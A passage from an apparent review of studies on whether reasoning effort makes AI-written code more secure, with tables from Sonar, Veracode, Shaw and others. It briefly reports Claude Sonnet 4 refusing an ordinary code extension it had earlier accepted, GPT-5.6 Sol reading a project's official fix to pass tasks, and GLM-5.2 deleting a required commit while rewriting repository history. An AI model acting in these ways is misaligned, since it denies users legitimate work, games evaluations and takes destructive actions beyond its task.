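| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.3 → 44.7 | 12.6 → 11.1 | 55.9 → 55.8 | 77 → 80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 → 22.4 | 9.5 → 9.6 | 28.1 → 32.0 | 66 → 70 |
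| Qwen3 4B | 18.8 → 19.4 | 9.2 → 9.0 | 28.0 → 28.4 | 67 → 68 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10.8 → 11.6 | 10.1 → 9.9 | 20.9 → 21.5 | 52 → 54 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4.1 → 6.8 | 11.3 → 9.6 | 15.4 → 16.4 | 27 → 41 |

With thinking on, both the joint rate and the conditional rate rose for all five models. Qwen3 8B wrote noticeably more working programs, and its rate of working but insecure programs rose by only 0.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the same share of tasks either way, so its small gain was entirely in security. Apart from Qwen3 8B's 0.1-point increase, these results don't fit any version of the tradeoff that involves a loss of security.

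Most of the gains are small, however. Claude's 1.4-point gain is about 11 of the 792 tasks. Rawal and colleagues also used different temperatures, 0 without thinking and generally 0.7 with it. They limited thinking to the lowest setting or to 4,000 tokens, so the results don't cover long reasoning.

Claude's overall gain also combines two opposite changes. Its joint rate on the SecCodePLT tasks rose from 47.8% to 53.5%. Those tasks make up about half of the total, so for the overall rate to rise by only 1.4 points, the rate on the BaxBench applications must have fallen, from roughly 39% to 36%. By the same subtraction, the working-but-insecure rate on those applications also appears to have fallen, by about one point. If both sets of figures come from the same runs, thinking made Claude slightly worse at writing complete applications that worked, and the working ones were about as secure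 as before.

DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 are related but differ in training, so comparing them is not the same as switching reasoning on and off in one model. R1 had a higher joint rate, 44.4% against 39.8%, almost entirely because it wrote more working programs. The conditional security rate was nearly the same, at about 80% for V3 and 81% for R1.

Some of the requests also state a security requirement. One is for a function that signs messages and must raise an error if the user picks an insecure algorithm. If thinking helps a model keep track of explicit instructions like this one, the conditional rate will rise on these tasks even if the model is no more likely to consider security unprompted. Rawal and colleagues do not separate the requests that mention security from those that don't.

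### Requests that change during a conversation

Rawal and colleagues also turned each request into three conversations of three messages each. In the expansion conversation, the user adds features one at a time, for example by asking for a function that runs a system command, then for one that accepts an argument, and then for one that accepts any number of arguments. In the editing conversation, the user changes the request, and in the refactoring conversation, the user asks for a tidier program. The researchers ran the tests on the final result of each conversation.

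For the Claude and Qwen3 pairs, thinking raised the joint rate in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and none of the four declines exceeded half a percentage point. The results were different for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, which the researchers ran with and without thinking on the SecCodePLT tasks only.

| Model and type of request | Joint rate, thinking off → on (%) | Working-but-insecure rate, off → on (%) |
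|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single message | 52.8 → 53.2 | 12.1 → 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expansion | 43.1 → 34.9 | 11.2 → 18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, editing | 43.6 → 47.8 | 10.5 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, refactoring | 56.1 → 55.4 | 13.2 → 12.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single message | 45.8 → 52.5 | 10.3 → 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, expansion | 41.9 → 36.4 | 16.0 → 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, editing | 43.1 → 41.4 | 11.2 → 15.5 |
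| Gemini 2.5 Flash, refactoring | 48.6 → 50.4 | 15.5 → 15.5 |

Flash's editing results fit the strongest version of the tradeoff. With thinking on, it wrote working code more often (56.9% of tasks, up from 54.3%) but working and secure code less often. Its single-message results fit only the weaker versions. The functional rate rose by about nine points and the joint rate by almost seven, while the working-but-insecure rate rose by about two and the conditional rate fell by less than one. The largest drop in security was Pro's on expansions, where the conditional rate fell from 79% to 66%. Correctness did not improve in exchange, since Pro's functional rate also fell slightly.

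Gemini's losses from thinking reversed when the same models worked through Aider, a program that lets a model edit files, which weakens the case for a real effect. There, thinking raised Pro's joint rate on expansions from 27.4% to 33.0% and Flash's from 7.0% to 19.5%. But a formatting problem made thinking look helpful for Flash, whose very low starting rate had little to do with reasoning. Without thinking, Flash often used up its permitted attempts to make an edit apply, and it reached 31.7% when the researchers let it rewrite the whole file each time. Sonnet 4's misplaced patches had similarly distorted its results, in that case by making thinking look harmful.

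The direct expansion scores may depend on whether a model repeats, replaces or merely adds to its earlier code, because the researchers test an expansion by joining the code from all three answers into one program. Without thinking, the two Gemini models had the highest joint rates on expansions in this comparison, above OpenAI's o3, which would be surprising if the scores measured only ability.

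Thinking models sometimes refuse to write the code. In the study by Rawal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking declined 2.7% of the editing and expansion requests. In one case it wrote a function that evaluates arithmetic safely, then refused to extend the function to run Python scripts with safety checks. It had accepted an equivalent request made in a single message. A refusal lowers both the functional rate and the joint rate without adding insecure code. Rawal and colleagues attribute the refusals to stricter safety filters, but they did not run Sonnet 4 without thinking, so the role of reasoning is unclear.

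### Cloud infrastructure

In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) tested whether thinking reduces security warnings in infrastructure code, which describes the servers, storage and network rules that a cloud provider should set up. An insecure line can expose real data as soon as someone deploys the code. One of the tested models wrote the 100 deployment scenarios, 60 simple and 40 complex. Shaw ran 12 model configurations on them and checked the resulting files with three static scanners. The main measure is warnings per declared resource, such as a storage bucket or a firewall rule.

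Claude Opus 4.6 ran at three settings: no reasoning, an instruction to reason step by step, and Anthropic's extended thinking. OpenAI's GPT-5 ran at its ordinary setting and at high reasoning effort. Each row of the table compares two settings of one model on the same scenarios. A negative number means fewer warnings per resource under the second setting. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect.

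| Comparison | Simple scenarios | Complex scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6: standard → extended thinking | −13.2% (p = 0.012) | −14.2% (p = 0.176) |
| Opus 4.6: prompted chain of thought → extended thinking | −12.0% (p = 0.0013) | −16.9% (p = 0.209) |
| Opus 4.6: standard → prompted chain of thought | −1.3% (p = 0.238) | −4.8% (p = 0.751) |
| GPT-5: ordinary → high effort | −10.2% (p = 0.153) | +2.0% (p = 0.701) |

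Shaw concludes that extended thinking gives a modest security benefit and that an instruction to think step by step gives none. The benefit is small compared with the gap between generated and human-written templates. On files of similar size, every configuration produced more than three times as many warnings per resource as the human-written templates.

A fall in warnings is hard to interpret here because many of the prompts asked for something insecure. One requests a server with a public address and an open port for remote login. By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 scenarios prescribe an insecure state, including 43 of the 60 simple ones, and those 43 account for 73.2% of the warnings on simple scenarios. If a thinking model closes the port, the scanners give fewer warnings, but the model has not done what the user asked. Shaw argues that the comparisons are unaffected because both settings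 receive the same prompts. Using the same prompts makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether the thinking model was more careful or followed the prompts less closely.

(Shaw's first version had described the prompts as purely functional. Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, discovered the problem by examining the published files, and Shaw corrected the paper.)

The experiment also doesn't show whether the files work. Nobody deployed them, and between 27% and 35% of the files from the leading models passed a check of the provider's required format. Across the 12 configurations, Shaw found almost no link between passing that check and having more warnings (a correlation of 0.158, p = 0.625), but with so few configurations, only a strong link would have shown up.

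A handful of files with inflated warnings per resource can also shift the mean substantially. On simple scenarios, extended thinking lowered Opus 4.6's mean from 12.12 to 10.53 warnings per resource, but its median only from 4.00 to 3.83. Shaw's resource counter misses many items in two of the four file formats, which makes their warnings per resource look four to six times as high as those of Terraform, the most common format.

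The measured effect of prompted chain of thought depends on the calculation. In the paired comparison on complex scenarios, it reduced warnings per resource by a statistically insignificant 4.8%. Averaged over all the complex files, the rate fell by more than half, from 4.38 to 1.90. In a separate statistical model that adjusts for the number of resources, the prompted version had 27% fewer warnings than the standard one (p = 0.041). Shaw's advice that the instruction provides no measurable benefit relies on the paired comparison and leaves out the 27% reduction.

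Shaw tested all 66 pairs of configurations within each group of scenarios, so a few would look significant by chance. After applying Holm's method, a standard correction for this, no two settings of the same model differed significantly. That correction is arguably too strict for a comparison the study set out to make. Applying it only to the eight comparisons in the table leaves extended thinking significantly better than prompted chain of thought (p = 0.010) but not significantly better than no reasoning (p = 0.084). The evidence that extended thinking is better than an ordinary request is therefore suggestive at best.

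Shaw also used a temperature of 0.2 for the standard and prompted chain-of-thought settings but 1.0 for extended thinking, because Anthropic's interface requires 1.0 when thinking is on. The higher temperature could therefore account for some of the difference in warnings between extended thinking and the other two settings, including the comparison with prompted chain of thought, which is the most significant in the table. Running the standard setting at several temperatures would have shown how much randomness alone changes the warnings.

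The GPT-5 results offer little support for the finding. Warnings fell on simple scenarios, but not significantly, and rose slightly on complex ones. Shaw lists the model's ordinary setting as having no reasoning mode, but GPT-5 reasons by default, so the comparison may be between some reasoning and more reasoning.

Opus 4.6 reasoned very little even with thinking switched on. It used a median of 29 reasoning tokens on simple scenarios, about a sentence or two, and 151 on complex ones, where the median answer was 18,533 tokens long. For such a model, the setting allows reasoning but doesn't require it. Either 29 tokens are enough to reduce warnings by 13%, or something else that changed with the setting, such as the temperature, contributed to the drop. Shaw suggests that models may write infrastructure code from recall rather than by working through a problem, and proposes experiments that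 force them to reason for longer.

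## What changes as a model is given more reasoning effort

If reasoning trades security for correctness, more reasoning should make the tradeoff larger. Running one model at several effort levels would test this, whereas turning reasoning on or off only compares some reasoning with none. Researchers have run models at several effort levels many times to measure correctness, but the main evidence on security is a 2025 experiment by the software company Sonar, which relied on static analysis.

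### GPT-5 at four effort levels

Sonar's *How reasoning impacts LLM coding models* (2025) covers GPT-5's attempts at more than 4,400 Java tasks at minimal, low, medium and high reasoning effort. Sonar scanned the programs with SonarQube, a static analyser it sells, so it has a commercial interest in finding flaws that ordinary review would miss. Its report concludes that developers need "rigorous static analysis". The fifth row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

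| | Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional pass rate | 75.4% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Lines of code | 490,010 | 561,325 | 611,112 | 727,154 |
| Issues found | 13,057 | 13,887 | 16,629 | 19,968 |
| Issues per passing task | 3.90 | 3.88 | 4.57 | 5.50 |
| Issues per 1,000 lines | 26.6 | 24.7 | 27.2 | 27.5 |
| Cost of the run | $22 | $47 | $64 | $189 |

Most of the gain in correctness came from the first increase in effort. Medium and high effort differed by about one task, though high cost three times as much. The pass rates come from only 543 short exercises, and GPT-5 already scored 96% on the easier 158 at low effort, which left little room to improve. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) warns about the same problem after its model scored the same at all five effort levels on tasks it had already mastered.

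Issues per passing task rose from 3.90 to 5.50, mostly because the code got longer. High effort produced 48% more code than minimal effort and 53% more issues. Very few of these issues concern security. In an earlier report on the minimal setting, Sonar counted 60 vulnerabilities, 0.46% of all issues. Nearly all the rest were "code smells", patterns that make a program harder to maintain.

### Do the flaws become subtler?

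Sonar says that reasoning replaces common vulnerabilities with subtler ones. Path-traversal and injection flaws fell from 20% of vulnerabilities at minimal effort to none at high effort. Poor handling of input and output errors rose from 30% to 44%, and missing certificate checks, which let a program connect to an impostor's server, rose from 8% to 15%.

But these figures are shares of a total, so when one falls, others must rise. Suppose GPT-5 at high effort had avoided the injection flaws and most of the cryptography mistakes, but had otherwise made the same errors as at minimal effort. The share for error handling would have risen from 30% to 46%, even though the number of error-handling flaws had not changed.

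Sonar's report gives no vulnerability counts for the different effort levels, so the counts below are worked out from the published shares and are probably correct but not certain. At low effort, for example, 51.02% and 24.49% are 25 and 12 out of 49. The smallest totals that fit all the shares are 60, 49, 59 and 73, from minimal to high effort, and the 60 matches the count in Sonar's earlier report. Twice those totals would also fit, but only if every category at a given level had an even number of flaws.

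| Vulnerabilities | Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal and injection | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Misconfigured cryptography | 14 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Poor input/output error handling | 18 | 25 | 21 | 32 |
| Missing certificate checks | 5 | 4 | 13 | 11 |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Unsafe XML parsing | 6 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
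| Total | 60 | 49 | 59 | 73 |
| Total per million lines | 122 | 87 | 97 | 100 |

Part of Sonar's claim still holds. Between minimal and high effort, flaws of the first two types fell from 26 to 5, while all other flaws doubled from 34 to 68. Longer programs explain only some of that increase, since the other flaws also rose per million lines, from 69 to 94. This smaller rise could be due to chance. If flaws occurred independently, a count of 60 would typically vary by about eight between runs, and Sonar reports only one set of figures per effort level.

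The remaining flaws are harder to call subtle, since a password written into the source code is among the easiest flaws to spot, and SonarQube found all of these flaws automatically. They also don't seem more serious. Applying the same calculation to Sonar's severity ratings gives 40 vulnerabilities in the two most severe classes at minimal effort, 24 at low, 37 at medium and 40 at high. The number of minor vulnerabilities (18, 25, 21 and 33) almost exactly matches the number of error-handling flaws, so SonarQube probably rates error-handling flaws, the type that grew most, as minor.

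Sonar's claim holds up better for ordinary bugs. The shares work out to about 610 bugs at minimal effort and 684 at high effort. Among these, simple mistakes in the order of operations fell from 148 to 86, while threading bugs, which appear only when parts of a program run at the same time, rose from 122 to 262. Threading bugs are hard to reproduce and easy to miss in testing, but most are not security flaws.

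Raising reasoning effort from minimal to low seems to improve both correctness and security, since more programs worked and there were fewer vulnerabilities. From low to high, the pass rate rose by only about one percentage point, while vulnerabilities rose by half in total and by 15% per line of code. Neither comparison shows what share of all programs were both correct and secure, or what share of the correct programs were secure. Sonar scanned programs for all of the more than 4,400 tasks but ran functional tests on only 543, and it did not report which of those 543 contained vulnerabilities. The "passing tasks" in its main table also appear to be an estimate that applies the pass rate from those 543 tasks to the whole set.

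Sonar's later reports give vulnerabilities per million lines, which avoids the problem with shares, but they cover only one effort level per model. Sarkar's *OpenAI GPT-5.5* reports 75 per million lines over ten runs at medium effort. That is lower than GPT-5's estimated 97 at the same setting, but the difference reflects a change of model.

### How much correctness more reasoning buys

In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-32B five times with reasoning on and five times with it off, at the same temperature. In HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, a model writes a short function and then a harder one that uses it. In BugsInPy, a model repairs real bugs in open-source Python projects.

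| Benchmark | Tasks | Correct, reasoning off → on (%) | Runs with a significant difference | Typical reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1 → 76.5 | 2 of 5 | 3,318 |
| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1 → 69.5 | 0 of 5 | 2,221 |
| BugsInPy | 328 | 3.5 → 7.9 | 4 of 5 | 3,469 |

In one case, the model wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a correct 12-line function. The reasoning already contained the complete function, then continued for another 211 tokens.

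Huang and colleagues tested how much of a reasoning trace is needed by cutting stored traces short and having Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning off, write a new answer from what was left. On HumanEval Pro, it solved 76.8% of tasks with its full traces, 76.2% with the first three quarters, 74.2% with the first half and 72.0% with the first quarter. The researchers conclude that half of a trace can be removed without a statistically significant loss.

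The second half of a reasoning trace may still be useful. Half-length traces lowered scores by 2.6 points, about half of what reasoning had added. A loss of that size would be hard to detect with 164 tasks and a correction for 180 comparisons. Across four reasoning models and two code-writing benchmarks, half a trace did worse than the whole in seven of the eight combinations. The first half of a long trace may also differ from a trace that is brief from the start.

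Long reasoning can also leave no tokens for the program. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with a budget of about 32,000 tokens for reasoning and code together. On simple functions, most models rarely ran out of tokens, although OpenReason-7B did on 27.7% of tasks. On harder benchmarks, some models spent the entire budget on reasoning in more than half of their attempts. In 94% of the attempts that ran out, the model was stuck repeating the same text.

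As a remedy, Twist and colleagues inserted the marker that ends a model's reasoning when it reached a set limit, so that it had to start its answer. With a suitable limit, CodeReason-7B's average pass rate rose by almost 20 points. For most models, accuracy rose steeply over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off. On hard problems, however, the larger Qwen models often kept improving as the limit rose. On two sets of competition problems, Qwen3-32B scored 25 and 30 points higher with unrestricted reasoning than with none, but OpenReason-7B did best on average with no reasoning.

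Larger commercial models can also run out of tokens before finishing an answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so at high effort in the guessing game from *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), after using 30,000 to 61,000 reasoning tokens on a single call. The researchers set it to medium effort instead.

Like A.S.E's misplaced patches, an attempt that ends without code lowers the joint rate even though the model has written nothing insecure. Overflow can also raise the conditional security rate. If a model overflows mostly on difficult tasks, and working code for those tasks is most often vulnerable, the remaining programs will look safer than the full set would have. A study of effort and security therefore needs to report how many attempts ended without code.

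### Diminishing returns in current agents

Success rates level off similarly for agents, which can run commands and test their own work. The table gives results from three studies. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol on software repairs, *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two Claude models on 25 hard tasks in large projects, and *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 47 game-development tasks.

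| Model and tasks | Low | Medium | High | Above high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, repairs | 59.0% | 65.9% | 67.1% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5, large projects | 48% | not tested | 76% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5, large projects | 68% | not tested | 72% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, games | 14.9% | not tested | 40.4% | 38.3% |

The gains from low to high effort can be large. At high effort, Sonnet 5 solved seven tasks it had failed at low effort and still solved all the others it had solved before, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016). The declines above high effort are only one or two tasks each, so they are better read as a plateau than as evidence of harm. For the two Claude models, the top setting cost 2.4 to 4.5 times as much as low effort.

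*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) found a much larger benefit near the top of the scale. Raising effort from high to the next level increased the share of runs that were perfect at the first attempt from 28% to 89%, and cost 9% to 29% more. The study was observational, and its standard was stricter than eventual success, so small errors that other studies ignore would count here.

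*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares which tasks a model solves at each effort setting. Of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five at extra-high effort that it had failed at high effort, and failed eight that it had solved. The model had only one attempt per task at each setting, and in a check with four attempts, reversals like these were about as common as chance would produce.

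In one benchmark, some of the apparent gain from effort came from reading the official fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A security benchmark built from publicly fixed vulnerabilities could have the same weakness, in which case more effort would appear to make code safer because the model had found the patch.

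Higher effort also led agents to check their work more often, but not necessarily for the right thing. On a code repository cleanup task, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the task's hidden test required it to keep.

### The setting and the amount of reasoning

A limit on reasoning tokens sets only a maximum, and a model may stop well before reaching it. Opus 4.6, for example, typically used 29 tokens on Shaw's simple scenarios. A study that records the limit but not the number of tokens used can therefore wrongly conclude that more reasoning has no effect, when the model may not have reasoned more.

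*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured how much reasoning models used on questions about cognitive bias, with ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. A Claude model used averages of 437, 575 and 620 tokens, so raising the ceiling eightfold increased reasoning by about 40%. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens at all three settings because the service converted each request into the same effort level. A plot of GPT-5.1's security against the requested budget would therefore be flat even if reasoning affected security. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ignored the ceilings and reasoned at length even when asked not to reason.

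Asking for a specific amount of reasoning in the prompt works no better. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens of reasoning on school mathematics problems when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024.

Sun and colleagues found that named levels such as "low" and "high" behave more like a multiplier than a strict ceiling, since agents used more tokens at higher levels even on easy tasks that they solved at every level. The multiplier varies by model and task. In *GameASG-Bench*, which reports token use, reasoning increased by a factor of 3.7 from low to high effort, but only 1.4 from high to maximum. This smaller increase makes the lack of improvement at maximum effort less surprising.

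Reporting the tokens used is therefore necessary, but comparing long traces with short ones would introduce a new error. Models tend to write more on harder tasks, and those may be harder to solve securely, so long traces could accompany vulnerable code without causing the vulnerabilities. It is safer to compare effort levels on the same tasks and report the tokens used at each level.

### The missing security experiment

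As of early December 2026, no study published this year appears to have run security tests on code written by the same model at several effort levels. Recent benchmarks with such tests use only one effort setting per model. Wu and colleagues used the highest level for every model, and *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) used extra-high effort throughout. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) used each model's default or recommended level. Any of these teams could repeat its experiment at lower settings, since the tasks and tests already exist. They would need several runs per level, because at most about a quarter of outputs pass both the correctness and security tests on the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, and small changes would be hard to tell from noise.

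The closest results concern finding vulnerabilities rather than avoiding them. *SWE-Test* (2026) asks models to find a flaw by predicting an input that triggers it. When GLM-5.1 could see the results of its attempts, it succeeded in 15 of 60 trials at low effort, 17 at medium and 23 at high. Without that feedback, it succeeded in 4, 2 and 11. In *RustMizan* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 5's accuracy at locating the vulnerable lines in 95 Rust programs differed by only 0.2 points out of 100 between low and high effort. More effort may therefore help a model work out how to trigger a flaw but not locate it. In both studies, the model also knew it was looking for a vulnerability, which it would not know from a programmer's request for a new feature.

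## Surveys that compare reasoning models with other models

A survey gives many models the same tasks, so researchers can compare the average score of the reasoning models with that of the rest. Experiments that switch reasoning on and off, or change its effort, instead compare a model with itself. The best-known evidence that reasoning makes code more secure comes from a survey by Veracode, a company that sells software for finding security flaws. But reasoning models tend to be newer, and each company trains its models differently, so reasoning may explain little of the difference in scores.

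### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) introduced the test. Each task is a single function with part of its body missing and a comment that describes what the missing part should do. In one task, a Python function opens a database connection, and the missing code should fetch all columns from the users table where the id matches the one provided. As in the email lookup, the model can join the id onto the query or use a placeholder.

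Veracode wrote five tasks for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaws (SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection). In log injection, a visitor adds a false entry to the program's log by submitting text that contains a line break. The model receives code with a gap and an instruction to fill it, with no mention of security. Veracode then compiles the result if necessary and scans it with its own static analyser. The score is the share of programs in which the analyser does not find the flaw.

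Veracode runs no functional tests, so a function that never sends its query to the database would pass as secure. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found such cases extremely rare. If nearly all the programs work, the pass rate is close to the conditional security rate, but it can't show whether reasoning made more programs work. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a widening gap between code that works and code that works securely, but the rising figure in that comparison is the share of programs with valid syntax, which is a much weaker requirement than working.

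Half of the tasks test for cross-site scripting or log injection. Code is vulnerable to these only if a variable holds text from an outsider, and a model that sees one function often can't tell whether it does. Veracode deliberately avoided too many variable names that would reveal this. In the July 2026 edition, average pass rates were 87% for cryptography and 83% for SQL injection, but 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. A model that always passed the cryptography and SQL injection tasks but never sanitized a variable would score 50%, which is about where many models are. To score much higher, a model has to sanitize variables without knowing whether they need it. It could learn this sensible habit in training, without any reasoning when it writes the code.

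Veracode benefits when readers distrust generated code. Its press release for the July edition, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), advises companies to scan such code and recommends Veracode's products by name. The company therefore has a reason to publicise low scores, but no obvious reason to favour reasoning models over others.

### The scores from October 2025 to October 2026

The claim about reasoning began with Veracode's October 2025 update on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. These are some of the scores Veracode published.

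| Model | Reasons before answering | Security pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | yes | 72% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 70% |
| GPT-5 Nano | yes | 65% |
| o4 Mini, at ordinary and high effort | yes | 59% at both |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 59% |
| GPT-5-chat | no | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 51% |
| Grok 4 | yes | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | optional | 49% to 53% |
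| Qwen3 Coder, two sizes | no | 50% |

GPT-5 passed about 14 more of the 80 tasks than GPT-5-chat, which is unlikely to be chance. Most of the other differences amount to few tasks, since each task is worth 1.25 points. GPT-5 Mini passed 72%, or about 58 tasks. At most 40 of those can involve SQL or cryptography, so it must have passed at least 18 of the 40 tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection, about three times the usual rate.

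The next update, in spring 2026, showed no further gain. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 scored between 55% and 60%, and the newer Claude models scored about the same as the older ones.

In July, Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) ranked 11 new models, which scored from 50% (Qwen3.7-max) to 68% (GPT-5.5), with an average of 56%. The report also found that, among all the models Veracode had tested, reasoning models scored 56.3% and the others 50.6%.

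That comparison is largely between newer and older models. In the same collection, general-purpose models average 52.4% and coding models 51.3%, so the overall average must be somewhere in between. If all these averages cover the same models and weight them equally, only 13% to 31% of the models can be reasoning models. The collection goes back to 2023, before reasoning models were common, and Veracode notes that scores have risen slightly since then. Some of the reasoning models' 5.7-point lead may therefore come from their being newer.

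On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain of the series. The average had risen to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%. Veracode gave the previous high as 68%, but GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% a year earlier, so the best score had risen by one point.

Jeroen Vonk, who writes about AI on the site SparkOne, compared the published pass rates for each flaw and found that only the rate for cross-site scripting changed noticeably (*AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, 2026).

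| Flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Vonk could not reconcile these figures with the headline. The 18 models in the October ranking do average 62%, but the four flaws average only 50.4%. A three-point gain on one of the four flaws adds less than a point to the overall average. The set of models had also changed, from 11 to 18, so the higher average doesn't mean that any particular model improved.

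One possible explanation is that the rates for each flaw cover every model tested since the series began, so adding 18 new models would change them little. Veracode said in the spring that it had tested more than 150 models. If there were 150 earlier models, the 18 new ones would need pass rates of about 94% on SQL injection, 93% on cryptography, 40% on cross-site scripting and 14% on log injection to produce the October figures. These four rates average 60%, close to the published 62%. If this explanation is right, new models have improved at preventing cross-site scripting far more than the rates in the table would imply, and have hardly improved at preventing log injection. Escaping text before it goes into a web page is a standard pattern that many frameworks apply by default, while preventing log injection often depends on knowing where the text came from.

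### A review step or better training

Veracode offers two explanations for the jump in 2025. In its summary of the October results, Veracode (2025) suggests that reasoning works like an internal code review, in which the model weighs several ways of writing the code and discards insecure ones before it answers. The second explanation is that OpenAI taught its models about security while other companies were training theirs to refuse questions about attacks. The documentation for GPT-5 reports results on hacking competitions, so OpenAI may have included security examples in the training.

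If reasoning alone provided the review, reasoning models from every company should beat comparable models that don't reason. The closest comparison in the 2025 table is between o4 Mini and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released within two days of each other. Both scored 59%, and giving o4 Mini more effort made no difference. Outside OpenAI the advantage was slight. Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and the two Gemini models average 55%, and the five models in that edition that don't reason average 52.6%, a difference of two tasks. (The Claude scores are hard to use here, because Claude models reason only when the user turns thinking on, and Veracode's description of its method mentions no such setting.)

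The best evidence for the review explanation is GPT-5-chat's score of 52%, which should have been higher if OpenAI's training had simply made its models more security-conscious. But GPT-5-chat is a separate model that OpenAI tuned for conversation in ChatGPT, rather than GPT-5 with its reasoning switched off, so it may have lacked the relevant training as well as the reasoning.

Skill at attacking software doesn't seem to translate reliably into writing secure code either. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its strongest cybersecurity model, but in Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* it scored only two points above GPT-5.5. It gained 15 points in Python, or three of the 20 tasks, so it must have lost one or two tasks in the other languages. This is evidence against the idea that practice at hacking explains the 2025 jump, but not against the idea that OpenAI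 trained GPT-5 on examples of secure code.

The results fit a combination of the two explanations better than either alone. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 to consider security while it reasons, which o4 Mini had not learned to do and GPT-5-chat could not do because it does not reason. Veracode also suggests this possibility. The spring results could have tested it, because GPT-5.2 can run with or without reasoning, but Veracode did not state which setting it used. The combined explanation predicts GPT-5.2's low score if the model ran without reasoning. If it ran with reasoning, whatever made GPT-5 safer had disappeared within months. Running GPT-5.2 on the 80 tasks at both settings would be an inexpensive way to settle the question.

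### Surveys that also check whether the code works

Three surveys from 2026 ran functional and security tests on the same programs.

In one survey, Ilya Kabanov, of the publication The Weather Report, gave 200 tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some tasks were short snippets, and others came from SusVibes, a benchmark introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025). SusVibes consists of feature requests, taken from real projects, that human programmers had once answered with vulnerable code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but produced code that both worked and lacked the expected flaw on only 24% to 36%. The security company Checkmarx paid for the survey, though it says it neither designed the tests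 nor influenced the conclusions.

Kabanov also tested ways to improve the results. Asking a model to reason harder did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions. Such a large drop seems more likely to come from agents failing to finish than from worse programming, but Lagonsin gives no cause. Having the model write down the likely threats before coding worked much better, raising the joint rate to between 43% and 49%. Some models still named the right defence in their plans but left it out of the code.

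Wu and colleagues ran six models at maximum effort on the newer and harder Last Secure Code Benchmark, and the best produced working, secure code on about a quarter of the tasks. Several of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team. They used the team's model to write the task descriptions, and it ranked in the middle of the models tested.

Each of the 150 vulnerabilities appears in three tasks of increasing size, in which the model fills in a few missing functions, rewrites whole files, or rebuilds a large part of the project. The median reference solutions are 94, 480 and 2,480 lines long. Every model completed fewer of the largest tasks than of the smallest, but the joint rate of working and secure programs stayed level or rose, so a larger share of the working programs was secure. This is a counterexample to the idea that longer programs are less secure because they leave more room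 for mistakes. Wu and colleagues suggest that in the small tasks, the surrounding code makes the model more likely to recreate the original flawed design.

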